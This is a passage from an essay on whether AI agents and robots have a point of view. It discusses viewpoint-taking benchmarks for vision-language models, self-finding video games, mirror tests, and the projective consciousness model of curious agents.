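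This account would also change the problem of the desk lamp, because a policy has no origin that we could move to another object. It is a set of responses by one body to what that body senses, so we don't need to explain why its frame should be centred on the agent. But the robot that follows a yellow line also has such a policy, so anyone who thinks a point of view requires more than that robot has must still say what else is needed.

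The blind agents are hard to reconcile with a general claim that navigation needs no frame. They received coordinates as input, and their memories worked for journeys in both directions and for shortcuts over unvisited floor. Sighted agents may be closer to what Glennerster describes, since they can see at each moment what a blind agent has to remember. Wijmans and colleagues could not run the shortcut test on sighted agents, because their routes are already so short that a transplanted memory could barely shorten them.

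## Tests of whether models can take another viewpoint

Some philosophers hold that a system has a perspective only if it can treat its view as one among several. They would conclude that Poincaré's sea-polyp had no perspective, because it could reach out from its rock but never leave it, and so had no other view to compare with its own.

When a lamp is on our left, we know that someone facing us from across the room has it on their right. A creature that can represent the room only from where it is cannot distinguish "the lamp is to the left from here" from "the lamp is to the left". It treats the direction as a plain fact about the lamp, like its colour. We can say that the creature has a view from somewhere, but we can say the same of a security camera. According to this argument, the view becomes a perspective for the creature only when the creature can represent alternatives to it.

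The condition may be too demanding. The psychologist Jean Piaget described learning how things look to others as "the elimination of egocentrism", a phrase quoted in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A child who has not learned this yet already seems to have a point of view, and so does a cat. A defender of the condition can answer that the child has a view without having it *as* a perspective, but then the condition seems to be about knowing that one has a point of view. Either way, we can partly test for it, because a system that cannot work out how a scene looks from elsewhere does not meet it.

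### Robots that describe a rolling ball

In *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, Steels and Loetzsch (2008) built an early system that could take another viewpoint. Two Sony AIBO robots walked around a room until each could see both the other robot and an orange ball. An experimenter pushed the ball with a stick, and one robot described the movement to the other. The robots started with no words and no spatial categories. The speaker searched for a category that distinguished this movement from earlier ones, such as "ends on the right", and invented a word from random syllables if it had no word for that category. The exchange succeeded if every word was in the hearer's vocabulary and the hearer's interpretation fitted this movement but not the earlier ones.

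The success rate rose to 90% when both robots received their images from one camera, but never reached 10% when each used its own. A ball that rolls to one robot's right may roll to the other's left, so the robots could not learn the meanings of spatial words from each other. Steels and Loetzsch then let each robot estimate where the other was and convert the scene into the other's frame, and the success rate returned to 90%.

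The formula from the first section converts a position into the other robot's frame, with that robot as the anchor. Suppose the hearer is three metres in front of the speaker, facing back towards it, and the ball is at (2,1) in the speaker's frame, two metres ahead and one to the left. Subtracting the hearer's position, (3,0), gives (−1,1), and a half-turn gives (1,−1). For the hearer, the ball is one metre ahead and one metre to the right.

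At first, the hearer had to try each description from both viewpoints to see which one made sense. In a further experiment, the speaker could also express which viewpoint it had chosen, and the robots developed words for this. One robot used "votozu" for its own perspective and "remibu" for the other robot's. Hearers then had to convert between viewpoints far less often.

These robots come close to meeting the philosophers' condition. Each robot has two descriptions of the same scene, keeps track of which robot each description belongs to, and chooses between them. But Steels and Loetzsch programmed both the conversion and the distinction between "own" and "other", and the robots invented only the words. The same code would have described the scene from any position supplied to it, including that of an ordinary object such as a lamp.

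### Whose left?

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers increasingly use them to guide robots. Someone who asks a robot for "the mug on my right" means their own right, not the robot's.

Many spatial descriptions do not specify a viewpoint. A ball "to the right of the car" may be on the right as seen by the camera or by a listener in the scene, or it may be on the car's own right-hand side. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on computer-generated scenes of this kind in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, using a procedure called COMFORT. When the question left the viewpoint open, six models clearly favoured the camera's, as English speakers usually do, and the other three had no clear preference. When the question specified the camera's viewpoint, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time. When it specified the car's or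 the listener's, every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The models' default also followed English usage. English speakers say that a ball is "in front of" a tree when it is nearer to them than the tree is, as if the tree were facing them. Hausa speakers usually say this of a ball beyond the tree, as if the tree were facing the same way they are, so a camera image that shows which ball is nearer does not determine which one is "in front". Tamil speakers agree with English speakers about front and back but swap left and right. Lee and colleagues questioned GPT-4o in 109 languages, and its answers in both Hausa and Tamil fitted the English convention best.

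### Two benchmarks and their scores

*ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,700 multiple-choice questions about photographs and scanned rooms. Some use the camera's viewpoint, such as where one object is relative to another or which way a person is facing, and others use the viewpoint of a person in the picture or an imagined position in the room. One example is "If you stand at the bookshelf facing the window, where is the sofa?" The bookshelf is at (1.2, 0.5), the window at (1.2, 3.5) and the sofa at (3.2, 1.5). The sofa is therefore one unit ahead and two to the right, so the answer is "front-right".

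Such questions require a frame centred on a person or object, not one fixed to the room. Researchers often call them allocentric, but I will call them *other-centred*.

*MindCube* (2025) tests whether a model can combine a few photographs into one scene. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes its three settings: the camera turns on the spot in Rotation, moves around the scene in Around, and moves among the objects in Among. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to name what is on the left from the position of the third photograph. The answer is a set of display shelves, which the model can confirm from the first photograph.

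Scores on both benchmarks have risen. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 35.0% on ViewSpatial-Bench, compared with 26.3% for guessing. *SpatialOPSD* (2026) lists 45.6% for GPT-5 and 50.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. On MindCube-Tiny, a subset of about a thousand questions, GPT-5 scored 56.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.9%, compared with about 35% for guessing. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports similar MindCube scores for two later models, 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

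The newest results, from November 2026, are in *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which averaged accuracy over four spatial benchmarks, including these two. GPT-6 Astra scored about 73.6%, and the paper's own model, a specially trained version of the open model Qwen3.5, scored 74.0%. Models may still be well behind people. On a different test, in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 87.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.0%. The paper describes converting scenes between viewpoints as part of the main difficulty.

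Models can now answer some questions about other viewpoints, but their success is uneven. On MindCube-Tiny, GPT-5 got 94.5% of the Rotation questions right but only 38.2% of the Among questions, where guessing gives 37%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.0% on Rotation and 60.7% on Among. Both models could keep track of a camera that turned on the spot, but they had more trouble relating views from different places, which is closer to what the philosophers' condition requires.

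### Confinement or habit?

A model might fail these tests because it can represent a scene from only one viewpoint. It might also fail because of statistical patterns it learned in training, such as treating "left" as the left side of the picture.

The study by Wang and colleagues that quotes Piaget seems to support the view that models are confined to the camera's viewpoint. A toy monkey sits across from the camera with a card between them, and the model must say what the monkey sees. The card reads "81" from the camera's side, so the right answer is "18", the same string turned upside down. The 103 models, all publicly available and with at most 90 billion parameters, averaged 9.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. About 76% of their answers repeated the camera's view.

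Control tests on 24 of the models make it less likely that they are confined to their own viewpoint. These models scored 90.4% when they only had to recognise that the monkey sees something different, and 26.1% when they had to rotate the string without being asked about the monkey. Most of them could apparently represent that another view existed but could not work out what it contained.

The main task also has a flaw. Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright and the monkey as facing the back of the card, but a monkey behind an upright card would see a blank surface. It would see "18" only if the card lay flat between it and the camera. Some models may have failed because the question did not match the picture, but this does not explain the poor scores on plain rotation.

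In *Allocentric Perceiver*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the questions from ViewSpatial-Bench without the images. Its accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points on questions from the camera's viewpoint but rose by 1.1 points on other-centred questions, which suggests that it answers other-centred questions from habit. InternVL2.5-8B showed a similar pattern.

Wang and colleagues blame training captions for models' difficulty in taking another viewpoint. Suppose a man faces the camera, with a bag on the left side of the picture. One caption writer may describe the bag as on the man's left, meaning the left of the picture, while another describes it as on his right, meaning his right-hand side. Captions rarely specify which frame is used, so the model learns from conflicting descriptions of the same kind of scene. Wang and colleagues think the image then biases the model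 towards answering from the camera's viewpoint when the question is about the man's.

A rise of 1.1 points is too small to show that the images were misleading the model. It suggests only that the model got almost nothing useful from them on other-centred questions. This would happen if the model had learned the wrong frame from captions about as often as the right one, or if it had no way to convert between frames.

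Training can prevent many of these errors. Li and colleagues trained a small model on about 43,000 examples of the same types as the test questions, and its score rose from 35.9% to 82.1%. But on relative-direction questions from another benchmark, its score rose only from 46.0% to 46.9%, although it gained 9.5 points on route planning. The model may have learned habits suited to the first benchmark more than a general ability to change viewpoint.

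Training a model for robots can improve its answers from the camera's viewpoint without improving its answers from other viewpoints. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, RoboBrain2.0-32B, a model trained for embodied tasks, scored 4.8 points higher than the general model it was based on when questions used the camera's viewpoint. On questions that used another viewpoint, it scored 1.0 point lower, at 34.9%, close to the 34.0% expected from guessing. A robot that moves its own arm mostly needs to locate things relative to its own camera, so its training may do little to teach other viewpoints.

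Fu and colleagues provide the best evidence of something like confinement, because they used probes to recover the positions of objects from the internal activity of several small models. When the researchers rotated the recovered scene into the frame that the question required, it gave the right relation between the objects 95.1% of the time. When they read the relation directly in that frame, without rotating the scene, it was right only 33.4% of the time at the point where the model's written reasoning first mentioned the objects, and 47.2% at the last mention. The models had encoded the scene, but mostly in the camera's frame, even when their reasoning had moved to another viewpoint.

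This is consistent with the caption explanation, since captions that mostly use the camera's frame would train a model to keep the scene in that frame. It does not show how larger models such as GPT-6 Astra behave.

The phrase "confined to its own viewpoint" is misleading for most of these models, because the viewpoint is that of a photograph someone else took. The model was never at the camera's position and does not act from there. When people describe a holiday photograph by the left and right of the picture, we don't conclude that they are stuck in the photographer's position. The phrase is more apt for a robot that receives images from its own camera.

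We could test whether a model uses the viewer's frame out of habit or because it cannot use another by choosing phrases that captions use consistently. "The man's left hand" almost always means the hand on his own left, even when it is on the right of the picture. If a model can find the man's left hand but not the bag to his left, it can use his frame for some purposes, and habit is the better explanation. If it fails at both, it may lack any way to represent directions from his position. The test would need pictures of people in unusual poses, so that the model could not find the hand just by remembering where left hands usually appear in photographs.

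### What added maps and geometry show

Several groups have improved scores by doing part of the work for the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a system that uses separate programs to find the relevant objects in the image and estimate their positions in three dimensions. It sets the origin at the person or object whose viewpoint matters and works out which way they are facing. It then converts every position into this new frame and gives the model the results as text, without the image. To decide whether a bag is behind a man, the model only has to check whether one of the bag's coordinates is negative.

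This raised the average on other-centred questions by 8 to 11 points for the four models tested. GPT-4o, for example, went from 39.8% to 50.8%. Giving the image back to the model in the last step changed the average by only about 1.5 points.

The improvement shows that the missing conversion was a large part of the problem, but not that the model has acquired a perspective, because the added code only converts coordinates and would do so equally well for the lamp. The system must still work out from the wording whose viewpoint the question is about, which is a modest form of treating one view as an alternative to another. However, the monkey test suggests that many models could already recognise that views differ.

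Choi and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help in June 2026. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without further training, written maps of the scenes in MindCube-Tiny. The allocentric map placed the objects and cameras on a ten-by-ten grid. The egocentric map listed the direction of each object from a chosen viewpoint, such as "forward-left" for the display shelves. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent:

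| Maps supplied | Rotation | Among | Around | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocentric | 37.0 | 41.7 | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| Egocentric | 41.0 | 43.2 | 54.8 | 45.5 |
| Both | 55.5 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 52.2 |

The allocentric map already included the position and heading of each camera, so the model could in principle have calculated the egocentric map from it. The egocentric map helped because it gave the model the result of this calculation. When the model had to write both maps itself, it scored only 45.4%.

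Choi and colleagues conclude that egocentric information is important for questions that depend on a viewpoint. This is true of the task, but the map was egocentric only relative to the camera position in the question, and the model had no position of its own in the scene. The model was still wrong almost half the time, even though a correct egocentric map nearly gives the answer. Evidently, part of its difficulty was using spatial information in any frame.

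*SpatialBrain* (2026) describes a system that accumulates experience from earlier tasks. The system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on MindCube by 20.4 points but lowered its score on the egocentric questions of another benchmark.

The S-Mind model of Fu and colleagues uses no outside geometry program when it answers, so its results are harder to dismiss as bookkeeping. It has internal *spatial tokens*, extra positions in its sequence of text and images that hold a description of the scene. Whenever its written reasoning adopts a new viewpoint, it produces these tokens again, and it is trained to make them describe the same scene from that viewpoint. When the researchers probed it, it located points relative to a new viewpoint with 82.2% accuracy, compared with at most 37.3% for the comparison models.

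The network therefore performs the conversion itself, and its own choice of viewpoint triggers the conversion. The designers chose this behavior and calculated the training targets with the standard formula, but people also learn to take other viewpoints with a good deal of correction. S-Mind meets the philosophers' condition better than a model that receives its coordinates from a separate program, at least in its ability to represent alternatives.

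It is less clear how much the model's answers depend on these representations. When Fu and colleagues withheld the spatial tokens, average accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. They take this to mean that the ability has spread to the rest of the network, but the model may be answering many questions in some other way. An experimenter could test this by letting the model output its position, such as beside the sofa, and then replacing its spatial tokens with those for the opposite side of the room. If the model uses the tokens to answer, its answers should mix up left and right.

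## Tests of whether agents can find themselves in a scene

When a video game is shown from above and several figures are moving on the screen, the player can't do much until they know which one they control. Most people find out by pressing a few keys and watching which figure responds. A model that describes someone else's photograph doesn't have this problem, because it has no body in the scene.

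### What a first-person camera hides

The navigation agents in earlier sections didn't have to find themselves in a scene, because their cameras were fixed to the bodies they controlled. If two identical robots share a room and each steers by its own camera, neither can mistake the other's body for its own, because each sees from the body it controls. If we replace both cameras with one on the ceiling, each robot receives a picture of two identical machines. A robot that can't tell which one it controls may stop before reaching the charger because it mistakes the other robot, which is already there, for itself.

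A first-person camera is convenient for engineers, but it doesn't help test whether a robot represents itself, because a robot with an elaborate self-model and one with none could drive equally well from their own cameras. Even in games shown from above, designers often remove the agent's need to find itself in the scene by telling the network which object to use as its anchor.

In *The computational self*, the philosopher L. A. Paul finds that what she calls the "avatar problem" also occurs in first-person games. She proposes that people match what they see and feel with third-person representations of themselves. A player who sees through a character's eyes but also has a small map with four dots must still work out which dot is the character. A first-person camera removes the problem only if the agent doesn't need maps, mirrors or other people's descriptions of it.

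### The self-finding games

In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues test the proposal that an agent has a minimal self if it represents a body at a particular time and place and recognises that body as itself. An earlier version of the paper describes this recognition as a "tag" on the representation. For example, a warehouse robot's map might show unit 7 in the third aisle, and the tag would mark unit 7 as the robot using the map. The agent can tag the wrong body, and the right body can change, so the agent has to keep working out which body is its own. De Freitas and colleagues call this *self-orienting*.

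De Freitas and colleagues built several simple video games in which players had to identify themselves among a set of candidates to play effectively. The 124 human players were nearly optimal at this. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms were far from optimal, even though they can learn much more complex video games. The researchers suggest that this ability, self-orienting, allows people to cope flexibly with new settings, and they recommend it as a target for engineers.

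A small example shows what an optimal player has to do. Four identical figures move around a grid. The player controls one of them with key presses and knows what each key does.

| Key pressed | A moves | B moves | C moves | D moves | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | right | right | left | right | A, B, D |
| Up | up | left | down | up | A, D |
| Left | left | up | left | down | A |

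C matches the third press, but the first press has already ruled it out. If the other three figures move at random in four directions, each has a one in four chance of matching any press. The chance that the player has ruled out all three after n presses is therefore (1 − 1/4ⁿ)³, which is 42% after one press, 82% after two and 95% after three. A good player chooses informative presses. For example, if the other figures only patrol left and right, one press of "up" is enough to rule them all out.

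If nobody has explained the keys, the player needs more presses. The first press can't rule out any figure that moved, so the player has to press the same key again to see which figures repeat their move. A wall can also stop the right figure from moving. In BP35, a game whose rules Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) list in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, pressing "left" beside a solid block leaves the player's figure where it was. Someone who took every mismatch between key and movement as proof would rule out the right figure, so it is safer to treat a mismatch only as evidence against a candidate.

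Most video games don't require an agent to work out afresh which figure it controls. The player's figure usually looks the same in every episode, so a network can learn its appearance over thousands of episodes. When the figures are identical, the agent must press keys to find out which one it controls and remember how each figure responded. A policy that receives only a single still picture can succeed only by luck. This makes the gap between people and algorithms harder to interpret, because an algorithm might fail for lack of memory or exploration rather than for lack of any ability specific to recognizing itself.

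### Whether newer agents have closed the gap

Newer agents play unfamiliar games much better. In *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), eight language models that reason in writing before they act played twelve grid games that 32 people had learned in a brain scanner. The models received each object's colour and position but no name such as "key" or "goal". In one passage of written reasoning, a model works out which coloured object it controls.

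The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while deep reinforcement-learning agents needed orders of magnitude more. The best model solved 65% of its levels, people solved 75%, and a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent solved 28%. The models had some help from their instructions, which described how grid games generally work. For each further win on a level, people needed a median of 32 steps and the models needed 45 to 88, partly because some models replayed their first winning route move for move. This replay would fail if the controls had switched to another figure in the meantime.

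Agents have improved most on the puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it could keep only its notes. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% when it could keep its reasoning. With only notes, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%.

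Memory matters a great deal in these tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that kept the model's past reasoning and condensed long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level under the official set-up. A player that forgets which figure moved after the last press has to start working out again which one it controls, so forgetting may have caused some earlier failures at self-finding.

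A perfect score on these games does not show that an agent is perfect at finding itself. Some environments may offer only clicks, so there may be no figure to find, and the designers made every first level easy so that players could get their bearings. Nothing moves until the player acts, so a slow reasoner has as much time as it needs. But an agent that can infer the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people should have little trouble finding itself among our four figures. Language-model agents with good memory probably now match people at this in turn-based games. The slow learning that Botos and colleagues found in deep reinforcement-learning agents suggests that those agents do not.

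### Learning what one's actions control

Researchers had a partial remedy for reinforcement-learning agents well before the self-finding games. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a network that predicts which action an agent took between two consecutive frames of a game. The network produces an *attention mask*, a grid of weights showing which parts of the picture it relies on. In our example, A, B and D all moved right after the first press, but over many presses only A's movements reliably indicate which key was pressed. To predict well, the network must give most of the weight to the part of the picture that contains A.

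The agent's record of its own actions supplies the training labels, so nobody has to label the player's figure. Early in training, the mask may settle on the wrong part of the picture, so the network also has to predict the action from each cell of the picture separately. This lets it keep learning while the mask is poor. Once the agent can locate the figure it controls, its designers can reward it for taking that figure to new places instead of for any change on the screen.

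*Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) also starts by detecting the controlled figure, then works out how to move and what the other objects do. It cites De Freitas and colleagues as a reason for this order. In both systems, however, the designers decided that the agent should look for what it controls, so their success does not show that an agent would discover by itself that it needs to do this.

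A robot can use the same principle to learn the shape of its own body. It moves randomly in front of a camera and records its joint angles with each picture. A network then learns to predict which parts of the picture the body will occupy at any set of angles. Parts that move when the shoulder turns, but not when the wrist turns, belong to the arm above the wrist. The trained network can predict whether the elbow would hit the table in a posture the robot has never tried.

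Both methods can mistake other things for part of the agent. A crate that the figure pushes responds to the keys, and so does the figure's shadow. A brush in the robot's gripper moves exactly as a longer hand would, and the robot can discover that the brush is separate only by putting it down. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) argues that a robot also needs to assess how much control it has, given the current state of its body. It could do this by comparing predicted and observed movement. If the arm starts to land two centimetres from where the model predicts, the robot could slow down or relearn the model.

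### First-person agents at a mirror

A mirror brings the problem back for an agent with a first-person camera. Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, let eight vision-language models drive a simulated body whose colour they could not see directly. The room contained coloured cubes and an unlabelled mirror, and the agent had to go to the cube that matched its own body. The researchers then removed the mirror, or gave the agent a false statement about its colour, or added between one and six other agents, some of which could have the same colour. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for six of the models:

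| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false statement | Mirror and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 52 | 14 | 67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 |
| Gemma4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 |

Qwen 3.6 Plus gives the clearest evidence of using the mirror, because its score fell sharply without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with the mirror, but we can't credit the mirror with all of its success. When nothing in the room revealed its colour, it still named one in every attempt and was right about half the time. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every attempt of the basic test but still chose wrongly in 43% of them, so its difficulty was in using the reflection rather than finding it.

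The room with other agents comes closest to a self-finding game, since the agent could move and see which reflection moved with it. The scores do not show that any model did this. An agent that squarely faces a flat mirror sees its own reflection straight ahead, so it could pick out the right one by position alone. It could also choose the right cube after mistaking another agent of the same colour for itself. The researchers did not repeat this condition without the mirror, which makes Claude's 67% hard to interpret. The percentages are consistent with only 21 attempts per condition, so chance may explain part of Gemini's surprising improvement when other agents were present. None of the eight models is among those that later did well on the ARC games.

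### Self-representation or one more object

De Freitas and colleagues describe their players as identifying themselves. A sceptic can point out that the same process of elimination works for anything with controls. Someone with four identical toy cars and one remote control can find the right car by pressing buttons, and nobody would say that she has found herself. The 124 players also knew that they were people in front of a screen. On this reading, they worked out what caused a figure on the screen to move, without identifying that figure as themselves.

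The other reading is about what the player does next. Once a figure has the tag, the player plans from its position and tries to avoid whatever threatens it. Unit 7 needed this connection between an entry on its map and its own brakes. The driver of the toy car makes a similar connection while she plays, and she may well say "I'm stuck behind the sofa".

Tracking what the player controls and keeping a tag on the figure that is the player can give different answers. In another of the games that Liu and colleagues studied, a grey clone replays the player's successful moves. The key presses therefore move two figures, one later than the other, and a search for everything the player influences would find both. One participant described the clone as following them, which treats only the first figure as the player. If the batteries in a game controller run out, the figure stops responding and a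 system that tracks only current control would lose it, but the player still regards it as hers.

An experimenter could turn this second case into a test by letting an agent find its figure, disconnecting the controls, and then sending a hazard towards one of the four figures. The agent has one remaining button, which pauses the game for a small penalty. If it pauses only when the hazard approaches the figure it used to control, it has kept the tag after losing control. The sceptic could still say that the agent has learned which object its score depends on. But the agent would then be connecting one body with its past actions, present risks and future plans, and it is less clear what the sceptic thinks is missing, apart from experience.

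*Reverse-engineering the centered self* formally models this broader ability. The standard mathematics of acting under partial observability describes how an agent should solve a problem but, as researchers usually interpret it, does not explicitly represent the agent as doing so from its own perspective. In the extended model, the agent first centres itself on one representation of itself and its world, chosen at a higher level, and then plans from there. In two sets of "centering games", the model reproduced features of agent-centred problem solving that alternative models missed, especially the difficulty of searching through possible ways to represent a problem.

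This model describes more than locating the controlled object, and the toy car example shows that locating it is not enough for self-representation. A score on a self-finding game measures how quickly a player places the tag. It gives much less information about the tag's later effects, and the two readings differ about those effects.

### Frames and self-identification come apart

An agent can control a body without an egocentric frame. In a grid game where "up" means up on the screen, it can find its figure in row 12 and the exit in row 5, then press "up" seven times. It might internally represent the exit as ahead or behind, as some navigation agents may do, but neither the task nor the input requires it.

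An agent can also have an egocentric frame without identifying anything as itself. The basic vacuum measures distances from its own body, but nothing in it picks out that body as one object among others. The agents at the mirror are a less extreme example. Each one saw from its own position and turned left or right relative to its own heading, yet several could not use their reflection to work out which cube matched them. Their failure shows that an egocentric view alone does not tell an agent which of the bodies it sees is its own. It does not show that the agents were unable to think about themselves, since the shopper at the dark window could think about herself and still failed to recognise her reflection.

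Self-identification can still help an agent build an egocentric frame. After the third key press in our example, the player can put A at the origin and calculate that the exit is to A's right. Before that, it would have to keep a separate set of coordinates for each remaining candidate.

We could separate the two in a single agent by giving it a first-person view from A, then switching its controls to D without telling it. When the agent pressed "forward", its view would stay still and D would move in the distance. An agent that relied entirely on its frame would keep steering as if it were at A. One that could reassign the tag would notice that D now followed its commands and plan D's route while still seeing from A.

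## Agents designed to have a perspective

Engineers built most of the agents so far to win games or reach goals, and we could only ask afterwards whether those agents had a point of view. Some researchers instead start from a theory of what a perspective is, build an agent with the features the theory requires, and see how it behaves. The agent's behaviour supports the theory only if it goes beyond what the designers put in and simpler designs can't match it. The results also depend on whether the theory defines a perspective as a way of arranging space around a viewpoint or as a lasting attitude to the world.

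### A space with a horizon

In *The Projective Consciousness Model* (2023), Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues review a theory of the spatial kind, which they have developed since 2017. Williford, Bennequin and colleagues give the theory's main argument in *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* (2018). They observe that railway tracks seem to converge, that experienced space ends in a horizon, and that we experience everything from a point we can't find among the things we see. Euclidean space has no horizon and no special point, so they conclude that a field of consciousness with a point of view "cannot be Euclidean". They propose that it is a projective space, where parallel lines meet at infinity.

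A rigid transformation, such as the change of frame in the first section, shifts and turns a scene without altering any distance or angle. A projective transformation keeps straight lines straight, but it can change distances and angles. The model uses this one:

ρ(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) / (γz + 1)

Here z is the distance ahead of the agent, x and y are the distances sideways and upwards, and γ sets how strongly things shrink as they get farther away. If γ is 0, nothing changes. Suppose that γ is 1 and a rail runs straight ahead, one metre to the agent's right. Ignoring height, points on the rail move as follows:

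| Metres ahead | Real position (x, z) | Internal position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 9 | (1, 9) | (0.1, 0.9) |

The two internal coordinates always add up to 1, so the rail is still straight, but it now runs toward the point (0, 1), as does a matching rail on the left. The infinite track fits into an internal depth of 1. Its first metre takes up half of that depth, and the tenth metre takes up less than a hundredth.

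Mathematicians write such transformations as four-by-four matrices. Each point gets a fourth number, which starts at 1. A rigid movement leaves this number at 1, while ρ changes it to γz + 1. Dividing the other three numbers by the fourth gives the point's new position. Williford and colleagues use this extra dimension to explain why we can't find our own viewpoint. The centre of projection lies outside the three-dimensional space, much as a painter's eye lies outside the painting. This resembles Perry's view that the perceiver is a background condition of seeing and not part of what is seen.

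Agent-centred coordinates are Euclidean and have an origin, so the argument against Euclidean space holds only for the horizon and the shrinking of distant objects. The formula for ρ also works with the desk lamp at the origin, and video game graphics software performs similar transformations many times a second. Therefore, even if consciousness requires projective geometry, as Williford and colleagues claim, the geometry isn't enough for consciousness. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of several theories, notes that the perspectival character of experience is both an axiom of the model and one of the things it is meant to explain.

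*The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness* (2024) uses the model to make the testable prediction that experienced space is a projective transformation of real space. The human evidence is mixed. Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues (2025), in *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space*, cite findings that people blind from birth draw groups of objects from imagined standpoints about as well as blindfolded sighted people, so perspective doesn't depend on ever having had retinal images. But they also report that visual space seems Euclidean in some conditions and curved in others, and may break the simple rules of linear perspective. The model can fit these results because its projection varies with the person and the situation, but this also makes it harder to refute. Its account of why the moon looks larger near the horizon is a better test, because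 it predicts how strong the illusion should be in different contexts.

### Curiosity in two geometries

According to *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2020), an agent stores an unconscious model of the world in Euclidean coordinates. Consciousness converts this model into a view from where the agent is, or from where an action would take it, so that the agent can compare the likely outcomes. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues tested the effect of geometry by building two simulated agents that differed only in their internal space, which was Euclidean for one and projective for the other.

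Each agent looks for an object and has a belief about its location, in the form of a probability for every position. It works like this:

1. For each possible move, the agent calculates how its belief would look from the new position.
2. It calculates the move's *epistemic value*, which is how much it expects the next observation to tell it about the object's position.
3. It makes the move with the highest value, observes the object through a noisy sensor, and updates its belief.

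The agents act only from curiosity, in the sense that they prefer informative observations. For example, they prefer an observation expected to narrow eight possible cupboards down to two over one expected to narrow them down to four.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved that the projective agent will approach the object, provided that it always faces the object and its sensor's error is small. The sensor's error has the same size everywhere in the internal space, so the projective agent can locate the object more precisely by enlarging the region around it, which it can do only by getting closer. The volume of a small region changes by a factor of 1/(γz + 1)⁴. With γ at 1, this factor is 1/256 at three metres and 1/16 at one metre, so moving from three metres to one makes the region sixteen times larger. The Euclidean agent has no reason to move, because the region stays the same size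 in its internal space wherever it goes.

The simulations matched the proof. With the object two units away, each agent could step in any of eight directions or stay put. Over 20 rounds, the projective agent always approached and the Euclidean agent never moved. The proof shows only that no move is better than staying still for the Euclidean agent. It never moved because the program kept it in place when the values were tied. If the program had broken ties at random, the agent would have wandered.

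A second simulation had two objects and a field of view so narrow that the agent could see only one at a time. Looking at an object made further looks at it less valuable, while getting closer made them more valuable. The projective agent therefore tended to approach one object for a while and then turn to the other. A higher γ made it stay with an object longer, and a more accurate sensor made it switch more often. If it switched too often, it turned away before reaching anything. With γ at 0, the agent switched between the objects more often than in any other condition but approached neither.

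### The geometry or the sensor

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues built two agents with egocentric frames, one with a space that shrinks with distance and one with a space that doesn't. The experiment therefore doesn't compare an agent that has a viewpoint with one that lacks it.

Even this difference may not explain the behaviour. If γ is 1, an internal depth error of 0.01 corresponds to about 4 centimetres for an object one metre away and about 16 centimetres at three metres. In effect, the projective agent's sensor gets less accurate with distance, while the Euclidean agent's does not. If we gave the Euclidean agent the other agent's sensor, with its errors converted to metres, it would approach the object too. This follows from the definition of epistemic value as *mutual information*, the amount we learn about one quantity by observing another. Mutual information doesn't change when we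 convert both quantities into other coordinates, as long as we can convert them back.

A defender of the model could reply that the precision of a brain's internal space may be limited, however good the senses are. If that space is projective, its geometry would make the brain represent distant things less precisely. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the simulation assumes it by fixing the size of the error in internal coordinates. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say that their results add support to the projective consciousness model, though they still want to compare more realistic sensors, among other things. I think the results show that the model can produce curious behaviour, but they don't show that the model is necessary for it.

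The formula also comes from assumptions about experience. In *Influence of the geometry of the feature space on curiosity based exploration*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues (2023) explain that it follows from requiring the subject to be at the centre of its internal world and nearby proportions to match reality. Neither agent learned its geometry, unlike the simulated arm that worked out a spatial layout from its own movements.

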